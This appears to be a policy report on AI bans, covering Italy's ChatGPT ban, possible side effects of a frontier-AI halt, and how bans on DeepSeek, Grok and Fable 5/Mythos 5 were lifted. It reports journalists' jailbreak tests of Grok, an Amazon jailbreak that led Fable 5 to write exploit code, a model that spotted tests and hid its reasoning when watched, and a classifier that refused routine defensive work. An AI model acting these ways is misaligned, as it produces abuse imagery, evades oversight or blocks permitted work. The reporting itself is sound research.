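The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly to the ban or to ChatGPT's return. The researchers suggest that gains for some firms may have cancelled losses for others. To check whether exposed firms were just more sensitive to bad news about Italy, they also looked at the day in August 2022 when the ratings agency Moody's lowered its outlook for the country's debt. Exposed firms did not do worse than other firms that day.

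A loss of 8.7% is far too large to reflect four weeks without a chatbot. A firm worth 20 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.4% of its value (1/240) if it earned nothing for a month. Investors must have been reacting to something else, such as the prospect of years of stricter regulation, so the fall is better evidence of their fears than of firms' losses from the ban. Exposed firms' shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues attribute this to lasting doubts about regulation, but the same pattern would appear if the fall had a cause unrelated to ChatGPT.

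The work on financial analysts is better controlled because it compares people covering the same company. Bertomeu and colleagues identified 177 analysts who covered Italian firms, and their telephone numbers indicated that about a third were based in Italy. During the ban, analysts in Italy were 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast than those abroad. The gap between the prices buyers offered and sellers accepted for Italian shares also widened, a sign that investors were less sure what the shares were worth.

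*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, adds evidence linking the ban to the analysts' behaviour. Software that detects AI-written text found less of it in Italian analysts' reports during the ban. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more AI-assisted, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause. Their forecasts also became less accurate. The result on exposed firms' share prices has weaker support because it does not appear in the abstract.

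In an article from Washington University in St. Louis, Bertomeu calls for regulators to weigh the drawbacks of an action against its benefits and consult the public before taking it. The Italian studies estimate the ban's drawbacks for programmers, investors and analysts, but not how much privacy it protected.

### Schools and police

Researchers could also use difference-in-differences to compare schools or cities with and without bans, but the results would be harder to interpret. A school can block a chatbot on its own network while pupils go on using it at home. If their exam results then match those of pupils elsewhere, either the chatbot made no difference or the pupils never stopped using it. A convincing study would have to measure use as well as grades. It would also have to account for schools choosing whether to impose a ban, since those that do may already have more trouble with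 cheating.

A ban on police facial recognition might leave more offenders free, but the effect could easily be too small to detect in a city's crime figures. Suppose a ban stops 50 searches a year, a fifth of them would have led to an arrest, and each arrest would have prevented five crimes. The ban then causes 50 extra crimes a year. In a city that records 50,000 a year, that is an increase of 0.1%, far smaller than the normal variation between years. Finding no change in total crime would therefore be weak evidence that the ban was harmless. A more sensitive measure would be the share of cases solved for the offences in which police most often use face searches. But many of the bans began between 2019 and 2021, so the pandemic, which changed crime differently in different cities, could still distort comparisons.

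### Longer bans on tools that firms depend on

ChatGPT was four months old when Italy lost access to it. Few firms could have reorganised their work around it by then, other AI tools remained available, and most people expected it to return. Programmers could put off difficult tasks for a few weeks, and managers had little reason to retrain staff or buy a substitute. The estimates for programmers cover only the first few days, so they mainly reflect the disruption caused by a sudden change.

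A study of a four-week ban could miss most of the output lost during a longer one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm at first loses 10% of its output, and that this loss halves every week as staff adapt. The banned tool also keeps improving, so each month the firm misses a further half a percentage point of output. Over four weeks, the firm loses about 14% of one week's output to the initial disruption and about 1% to the missed improvements. Over a year, it still loses about 14% of a week's output to the disruption, but it loses more than a week and a half of output to the missed improvements.

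The harm could also shrink over time if suppliers that comply with the law offer replacements and junior programmers learn skills they would otherwise have left to the chatbot. If ChatGPT's errors did hold novices back in 2023, later tools that make fewer errors may not have the same effect.

An organization that depends on an AI tool takes longer to remove it and loses more by doing so, as the Pentagon's reported delay in dropping Claude suggests. Italian users, by contrast, only lost access to a website. Companies may also find a ban harder to evade, since they can't run their main software through an employee's private VPN without leaving records. A long ban on business tools could therefore achieve higher compliance than Italy's, and so do more economic damage.

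The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 affected more advanced tools, but it was worldwide, so researchers cannot compare countries with and without access. They would have to compare firms that relied heavily on the models with firms that did not, and the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

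## What side effects could a halt to frontier AI development have?

No country has halted frontier AI development, so researchers can only predict the side effects. Most of the predictions come from two debates. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and critics replied that a pause would do more harm than good. In 2026 several heads of AI companies called for "pacing the frontier", which means developing more capable models more slowly than companies could, without stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the best-known version of this proposal. Arguments about pacing only partly apply to a halt, because a developer that slows down still makes some progress while its rivals catch up.

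### Overhang

A halt could create an overhang, which is a build-up of unused potential, such as chips and algorithms, that allows a sudden jump in AI capability afterward. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) objects that most proposals would stop training but leave chip development alone. Developers could then train much stronger models as soon as the halt ended, and researchers would have had no intermediate models on which to find and correct faults. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) to such jumps.

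If the largest clusters of chips keep growing 2.5-fold a year during a two-year halt, the first training run afterwards could use 6.25 times as much computing as the last one before it. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, the first run would be equivalent to one about 56 times larger (6.25 × 3 × 3) than the last run before the halt.

Developers who never stopped would have got just as far in those two years, but in smaller steps. At these rates, progress is normally 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year, so a single 6.25-fold jump equals about 11 months of progress, and a 56-fold jump equals the full two years.

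The side effects of a halt depend largely on whether companies would keep buying chips. According to Belrose, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in two years, so a 6.25-fold increase in the largest cluster's computing power over that period also requires spending 3.6 times as much on it. Companies would have less reason to spend that much if they could not train larger models.

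Invesco's market commentary *Are we slowing down AI progress?* attributes demand for computing mainly to better models and wider adoption. A slowdown would threaten demand from better models, but Invesco expects adoption to keep growing because current models are already useful and will get cheaper. This forecast is weak evidence about a binding halt of several years, because Invesco is an asset manager with an interest in the investment boom and doubted that the laboratories were serious about slowing down. The table shows how the jump after a two-year halt depends on investment and research.

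| Yearly growth of the largest clusters | Jump if algorithms stand still | Jump if algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6.25 times | 56 times |
| 1.3 times (better chips, no extra spending) | 1.7 times | 16 times |
| None | None | 9 times |

Governments could restrict algorithms and hardware as well as training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research but allows chips to keep running existing models, so hardware could still accumulate. Belrose expects hardware research to be politically harder to stop, because consumer electronics and science use the same kinds of chips.

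A gradual exit would also reduce the jump. If regulators let the largest legal training run grow fourfold each year after the halt, while clusters still grow 2.5-fold, developers would use up a 6.25-fold overhang in just under four years. As Belrose points out, progress during those years would still be faster than if nobody had stopped. Governments also might not keep to a careful schedule.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder measure, under which each company would use at most 15% of its computing to make AI more capable and move the rest to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Companies could sell the computing they moved, so investment would probably continue, and so would the overhang. In one of their examples,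 a company would devote 64% of its computing to capabilities without a cap, so lifting the cap would let it increase that work 4.3-fold overnight with its existing chips.

### Displacement to rival countries

President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would let China catch up rapidly, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The research group Epoch, cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by only about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds two months because US companies often keep their best models in-house before release. Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months for a US-only pause is similar. Chinese developers release the weights of many of their models publicly, so the gap for open-weight models is probably similar.

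During a US halt, Chinese developers could keep copying US models until they caught up, but they might then advance more slowly, because they gain a lot from following others and would have nobody left to copy. They train their models on the answers of US models, a method called distillation, and buy training data at lower prices months after US companies have bought it. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the leading US companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation eliminates half of it.

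ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the US lead than many people think. But it examined limits on companies' resources and delays to releases, which are much milder than a halt. Even those could shorten the lead considerably. A 16-fold computing advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, giving up half of US computing would eventually take 3.25 months off the lead. That is a quarter of the full 13 months, but half of the 6.5 months that remain after distillation.

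Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that computing power matters more than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China overall. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. He therefore thinks a US company that lost its lead could recover it, helped by the same chips that make overhang dangerous. Parrack adds that the US lead is unreliable while rivals can steal US models, so time spent on security would help protect it. He is arguing for pacing, and his argument also depends on export controls continuing to keep chips from China.

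A halt lasting years would outlast any of these leads. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts this but still wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. The drawback is that the talks would use up part of the US lead, and four months of talks would use more than half of a seven-month lead.

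China's response may depend more on how much its leaders fear a catastrophe than on how many chips they have. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one possible outcome is that the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. That outcome no longer occurs once the laggard considers a catastrophe bad enough, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Amodei nevertheless wants tighter controls on chips, along with measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Beijing has dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, which suggests that they have done little so far to raise its concern.

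Moving AI development elsewhere makes it more dangerous only if the developers who take over are less careful. Belrose expects illegal laboratories and countries outside a pause to be less careful, and fears that the least cautious researchers would be the first to move there. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out. But the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the current leaders may not be more careful.

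### The cost of delay

Stopping AI development also delays any benefits it would have brought. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. On this view, some people who die during a halt would have been saved with the help of a more advanced model.

A simple sum weighs those deaths against the risk. Suppose that advanced AI would save b lives a year, that a halt delays this by T years, and that it lowers the probability of human extinction by d. If N people are alive, the halt costs Tb lives and saves dN on average, so it saves more than it costs when

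d > Tb / N.

If b is 10 million, T is two years and N is 8 billion, the halt leads to 20 million deaths. To save at least that many lives in expectation, it has to lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.25 percentage points. The table shows the result if the halt removes a tenth of the original risk. All these inputs are assumptions.

| Chance of extinction without a halt | Lives saved on average by the lower risk | Net effect after 20 million deaths from delay |
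|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | 60 million saved |
| 2.5% | 20 million | None |
| 1% | 8 million | 12 million lost |

Experts' estimates span this whole range. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The table's results also depend on how much of the risk a halt would remove. If the risk were 1%, a halt that removed half of it would save 40 million lives on average, enough to justify it. A halt that increased the risk, for instance through overhang, would not be justified at any level of risk.

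People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a halt. Amodei opposes stopping, although Scher and colleagues report that he has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. In his second essay on pacing, he rejects a fixed probability of disaster and says that careful developers can make the risks very small. thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The sum above also counts only people alive now. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

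The figure of 20 million lives could be too high, because a halt on stronger models might leave existing ones in use. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that today's models could still transform medicine and science and that people have barely begun to use them. If existing models could provide half of the benefit, the figure would fall to 10 million. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, wants to restrict only the most powerful models and let beneficial applications flourish. Scher and colleagues would also exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. These exemptions would preserve less of the benefit if the most valuable discoveries require more capable general-purpose models, as Amodei expects.

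Security is harder to assess because attackers and defenders use the same models. Amodei considers AI one of the best tools for defending against other AI. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) points out that defenders also need time, and may still be recovering from one powerful model when an open-weight equivalent appears. A worldwide halt would give them that time, while a halt in the United States alone would give them about seven months before attackers could obtain Chinese models as strong as the defenders' own.

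A slowdown could also prevent some accidents that delay development. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and he suggests that a steadier pace might lose no time overall. This argument does not extend to a long halt, which would delay development far more than the accidents did.

### Safety research

Belrose's main objection in 2023 was that a pause would damage alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Researchers learn by testing ideas on real models, and a pause would have confined them to GPT-4 or weaker systems, which Belrose thought they could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and Belrose says they produced theories that later proved irrelevant or misleading.

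Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, but thinks the situation has changed. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them for alignment risks was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would spend the time on running laboratories more reliably, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and better testing.

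Recent models offer plenty to study. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's Astra detected researchers' tests around half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. Researchers could investigate both problems for years without a stronger model. But they might still miss faults that appear only at higher capabilities, just as researchers before 2020 missed much of what mattered later. Extra time therefore probably becomes less valuable as a halt goes on.

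Nobody has measured how much safety research a year of halted development would produce. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks slowing down is not enough and developers must stop. He ridicules Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models, which would add up to only 84 days over the six further generations he assumes. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Scher and colleagues say even five years might not be enough, though that long a period might reduce the risk substantially.

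Some companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI systems do it. Scher and colleagues doubt that a brief pause followed by automation would succeed, because early systems may not be able to solve alignment, and systems that could may be too dangerous to build before it is solved. If they are right, access to newer models would help researchers learn more but would also increase the danger.

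A halt could increase the resources for safety research while restricting what researchers may do with them. In an example from Larsen and Dean, the share of a company's computing power used for research that does not improve capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. But they admit that they cannot define such research precisely, and Belrose considers alignment and capabilities almost inseparable. If every experiment needed official approval, safety researchers could make slower progress despite having more chips.

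### Surveillance and concentrated power

Belrose opposes even an effective worldwide pause, arguing that the global institutions needed to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of the halt they propose, such as centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. But they argue that continuing development would be even more dangerous. They warn that a private company with little public oversight could build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made.

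Researchers at the same institute were less sure in an earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). They rated the risk that the world becomes stuck under harmful rulers or values in four possible futures. They rated this risk medium under a halt, the same as under continued private development with light regulation, and high only under a US national project to dominate AI. The two positions are compatible if light regulation would not last, as Barnett and Scher expect. Still, even supporters of a halt see its main advantage as a lower risk of losing control of AI, and all these ratings are the researchers' own judgements.

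Surveillance would probably grow during a halt. As algorithms improved, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller machines, and governments that restricted research to prevent such improvements would have to watch researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the abuse of surveillance powers by defining them narrowly, sharing control among several countries and making enforcement transparent.

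A halt could also change the balance of power between AI companies. Companies behind the frontier could catch up, which would spread power more evenly, but strict licensing could concentrate it by keeping new competitors out. The New Indian Express reports a suspicion that large companies want regulation in order to shut out competitors. It also reports that Amodei would let laboratories coordinate under an exemption from competition law. His proposed legislation would cover only frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so smaller rivals would avoid its burdens.

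### Backlash and permanence

A halt could lose public support and collapse. When Italians lost ChatGPT in 2023, posts on X about the ban turned sharply negative, but a halt on new models would leave existing products available. In 2026 much public anger was directed at AI itself. 80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how hostility to data centres merged with alarm about misaligned agents that summer. Support for a slowdown may still weaken once people feel its costs. Scher and colleagues expect their proposed agreement to hurt industry and financial markets, and a fall in share prices would give opponents an obvious argument against it.

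Leicht worries about a different backlash. If incidents continue and nobody has prepared a workable way to slow down, politicians may close a laboratory or ban new models. He therefore thinks pacing could protect the industry from harsher measures. But he considers a full pause a blunder, because development would later resume from a worse position. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to another of his essays, lists the current conditions he considers favourable: little overhang, several competing developers and democratic control of the chip supply. It criticises him for treating a pause as a random draw from possible futures. Governments can choose at least some of the conditions under which development resumes, but Leicht has reason to doubt that they would choose well.

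A temporary halt could also become permanent. If the law required proof that a model was not hiding its intentions, developers might be unable to supply it for decades. Belrose expects the question of when to lift a pause to become a culture war, almost unconnected to progress in safety research. Overhang would also give cautious officials more reason each year to extend the halt. With clusters growing 2.5 times a year, the possible jump in computing power is 6.25-fold after two years and 98-fold after five.

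A longer halt would also mean more deaths from the delay. On the earlier assumptions, a 50-year halt would lead to 500 million deaths, so it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than six percentage points to be worthwhile. People who consider extinction likely may see a halt lasting decades as the right outcome rather than a side effect.

### How a ban's design changes its side effects

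Many of these effects depend on what a ban forbids. A limit on computing power is easy to state, but it also stops large models that would have been safe. According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, though he proposes no specific values. This approach would sacrifice fewer benefits if anyone could measure capability reliably, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The remedies in the table also have drawbacks.

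| Side effect | What it depends on in the ban's design | Measure that would reduce it | Drawback of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang | Whether chips and algorithms keep improving, and how suddenly the ban ends | Restrict research and raise the training limit in steps | Restrictions last for years after the halt |
| Displacement | Which countries take part | Include China, or else tighten chip controls and security | China may refuse, and chip controls may not reduce its wish to race |
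| Lost benefits | Whether the ban covers existing models and specialised systems | Exempt both | Developers may disguise forbidden work as exempt work |
| Weaker safety research | What researchers may still train and study | License safety experiments and give them more computing | Some experiments will also improve capabilities |
| Surveillance and concentrated power | What inspectors monitor and who controls them | Monitor only large clusters, under several countries' control | Smaller clusters become dangerous as algorithms improve |
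| Public backlash | Whether people lose products they already use | Keep existing products available | Misuse of those products continues |
| Permanence | Whether the law says when the ban ends | Set a lifting criterion and regular review dates | Political pressure may end the ban while the danger remains |

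## On what evidence have bans on AI been lifted?

Most bans on AI products that have ended lasted less than three months. Regulators usually took the developer's word that it had fixed the problem, and seldom published a test of the fix. Two American states asked for more evidence. Virginia made the return of police facial recognition depend on federal accuracy tests, and New York commissioned a study of facial recognition in schools and then kept its ban.

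A developer's own tests describe what its product does, whereas a promise describes only what the company intends to do. But the developer chooses what to test and what to publish. An independent test removes that choice, provided that the tester examines the product and setting that the ban covers.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its order on 30 March 2023. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on so much of it, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people. On 11 April the Garante listed the conditions OpenAI had to meet to have the order suspended.

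| What the authority demanded | What OpenAI had done by 28 April |
|---|---|
| A notice telling users and non-users how it processes their data | Published one and expanded its privacy policy |
| Consent or "legitimate interest", instead of a contract, as the legal basis for training | Claimed legitimate interest |
| A way for users and non-users to object to training on their data | Put forms online |
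| Correction of false personal information, or deletion where correction is impossible | Offered deletion and said correction was not technically possible |
| An age check at once, and a stronger system by 30 September | Asked users to confirm their age and new users to give a date of birth |
| A public information campaign by 15 May | Not yet due |

These changes were to notices, forms and legal claims, so the authority could confirm most of them by opening the website, and nobody had to test the model. Some were also weak, because a child could enter a false date of birth and a company that claims a legitimate interest may not have one.

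The authority let ChatGPT return before it had settled whether the service was lawful, and it continued to investigate. In December 2024, about 20 months later, it announced a fine of 15 million euros after concluding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had lacked a proper system for verifying ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. The authority had published a dated list of its demands, however, so outsiders could compare what it asked for with what it got.

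### DeepSeek in South Korea

In February 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had suspended new downloads of its chatbot app. The commission had recommended the suspension and DeepSeek had agreed, so it was not strictly a ban. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. DeepSeek conceded that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law.

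The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included text typed into the chatbot, which went to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said that it had stopped sending this text on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to ensure that the text already sent was deleted, to establish a legal basis for its foreign transfers and to publish a privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they were suspended, with a revised privacy policy in place.

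The commission could check whether the transfers had stopped without relying on DeepSeek, because an engineer can record where an app sends data from a phone. It could not check deletion as fully, because an inspector in Seoul cannot search every server in China for copies. So although the commission's investigation supplied independent evidence of the problem, some of the evidence that it had been fixed came from the company.

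### Grok in Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave all users of its chatbot Grok tools for generating and editing images, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). People soon used them to undress women in photographs. In nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, and The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65% when it also counted sexualised images of men and children.

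Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). The Philippines announced its ban on 15 January. All three governments said they would restore access only once X and xAI had shown that they complied with national law and had added stronger preventive measures, according to a commentary by the Singapore think tank RSIS (2026).

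Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) reports that, before blocking Grok, Malaysia's regulator sent notices to the two companies on 3 and 8 January demanding technical protections and effective supervision of content. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report bad images. The regulator found this insufficient because the risk came from the tool's design, and said the block would last until effective safeguards were in place.

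The Philippines restored access to Grok on 21 January, five days after its block took effect. Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) reports that xAI had promised the country's cybercrime agency that it would stop all manipulation of content. The government later accepted narrower measures, namely tighter limits on prompts about real people and stricter enforcement of xAI's own rules, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). Officials cited a technical assessment by several agencies, and one official said, "We checked the safeguards". But they also said their conclusion rested on information from xAI, and they announced no test results.

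Malaysia lifted its block on Grok on 23 January, after 12 days. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that the regulator had met representatives of X and taken account of their explanations and "initial confirmation". The communications minister said that users could no longer make obscene edits and that "this confirmation was made by X", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia lifts ban on Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*.

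Indonesia lifted its ban on Grok after about three weeks, once X had sent the government a letter listing stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for handling incidents. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. His ministry would verify the measures after restoring access and could reimpose the ban if it found violations. The other two governments also said they would keep monitoring the service.

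This order of events works well when officials can spot the harm quickly and stop it by blocking the site again. It protects the people in the pictures less well, because a new block does not remove images that users have already copied and shared.

### Tests of Grok after the promises

On 14 January X said that it had put measures in place to stop Grok editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, then asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions of fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another.

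| Round | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so the industry was plainly able to build effective safeguards.

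Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate in the second round was due to a change to Grok or to chance. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. By then, the Philippines and Malaysia had restored access.

These figures do not prove that X broke its promises to the three governments. The reporters worked from the United States and the United Kingdom, and according to DW, X said it blocked images of real people in bikinis and underwear only where such images were illegal. xAI had also told the Philippines that it would adapt Grok to the local market and exclude pornography entirely, Free Malaysia Today reports. A user in Manila may have faced stricter filters than one in London. The reporters also did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results concern images that some laws might allow.

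X's changes had an effect on X itself. The reporters found that Grok's public account no longer produced sexualised pictures in large numbers. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics also recorded an improvement there in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), with the figure it was tracking down to below 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's website and app still allowed far more explicit images, including full nudity. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors, which it reported to the French authorities.

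Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok that day and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This shows what people were using Grok for, not how often it refused, and a sexual image doesn't necessarily show a real person. Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January and was refused, but one prompt is very little evidence beside the 98 that Reuters tried.

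Taken together, the tests suggest that X had fixed the most public part of the problem, the posts on X, but left much of the rest. A regulator that checked only those posts would have seen a marked improvement and missed that the app still made the forbidden images.

Complaints continued long after access returned. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports claims that Grok was still hosting explicit images and that people were sharing them on X. On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that X's January statements about its new restrictions were "false, deceptive or misleading", because users could still make such images through the separate app and website. It also says that limiting the image tools to paying subscribers merely made the abuse profitable.

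xAI, now renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it suspends accounts or calls the police where necessary. No court has ruled on the claims. They add less to the evidence than they may seem to, because, as Rankin notes, both lawsuits draw heavily on journalists' investigations.

An independent check before lifting the bans would have taken little effort. Reuters ran its tests in four or five days with nine people and their own photographs. Officials in Kuala Lumpur, Manila or Jakarta could have run the same prompts over local connections on X, the app and the website, and published the counts. That would also have shown whether the regional filters worked, which the Reuters tests could not do.

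### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed the export controls on foreign nationals that led the company to withdraw both models from everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

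Researchers at Amazon had alarmed the government by reporting a "jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is Anthropic's main provider of cloud computing (Associated Press, 2026), so the finding did not come from a hostile source.

Anthropic and the government negotiated the terms of the models' return in private. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained available only to government-approved organisations in the United States.

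The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean at most a tenth as many failures as a 99% rate. Both figures cover only one known technique, so they don't measure how well the safeguards would resist a new one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to protect any model against every jailbreak, though it said nobody had yet found one that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's dangerous abilities.

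The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, also examined the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is the only reported test by an outside body in the episode, but the account of its result comes from Anthropic and includes no numbers. CAISI is also part of the department that had imposed the controls and had to decide whether to lift them.

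Anthropic says that CAISI's verdict covered the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If the safeguards were already extraordinarily strong on 12 June, that verdict cannot explain why the government banned the models then and allowed them on 30 June. The new classifier is the only technical difference that either side has described, and it deals with one technique.

The classifier also made Fable 5 less useful. It flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to CyberScoop, some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably safe, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing harmful. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got slightly past the classifiers but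 reached nothing harmful.

Anthropic objected that the ban had removed no dangerous ability from the world. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one vulnerability. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a story carried by TechCentral, that the flaws had already been made public and repaired. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but outsiders can repeat the comparison with publicly available models, and CyberScoop agrees that the abilities described in the report were not new.

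The objection is a better reply to the report than to the government's fear. According to CyberScoop, officials had concluded from the report that more serious jailbreaks of Fable 5 were imminent. A harmless result from one bypass does not rule out a harmful result from the next. To judge that risk, the government needed to know how hard it would be to unlock capabilities unique to the underlying model, and comparing outputs from a minor bypass provides little evidence of that.

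The government therefore relied on promises for the risks that nobody had tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. TechCentral reports that his department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick did not say what change in circumstances would be enough to bring it back.

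Critics objected to the process more than to the result. Some called the government's choice of "trusted" organisations for early access to Mythos 5 unfair and opaque. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, was more positive. He saw signs of a process for setting standards for US models, and asked how the government would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

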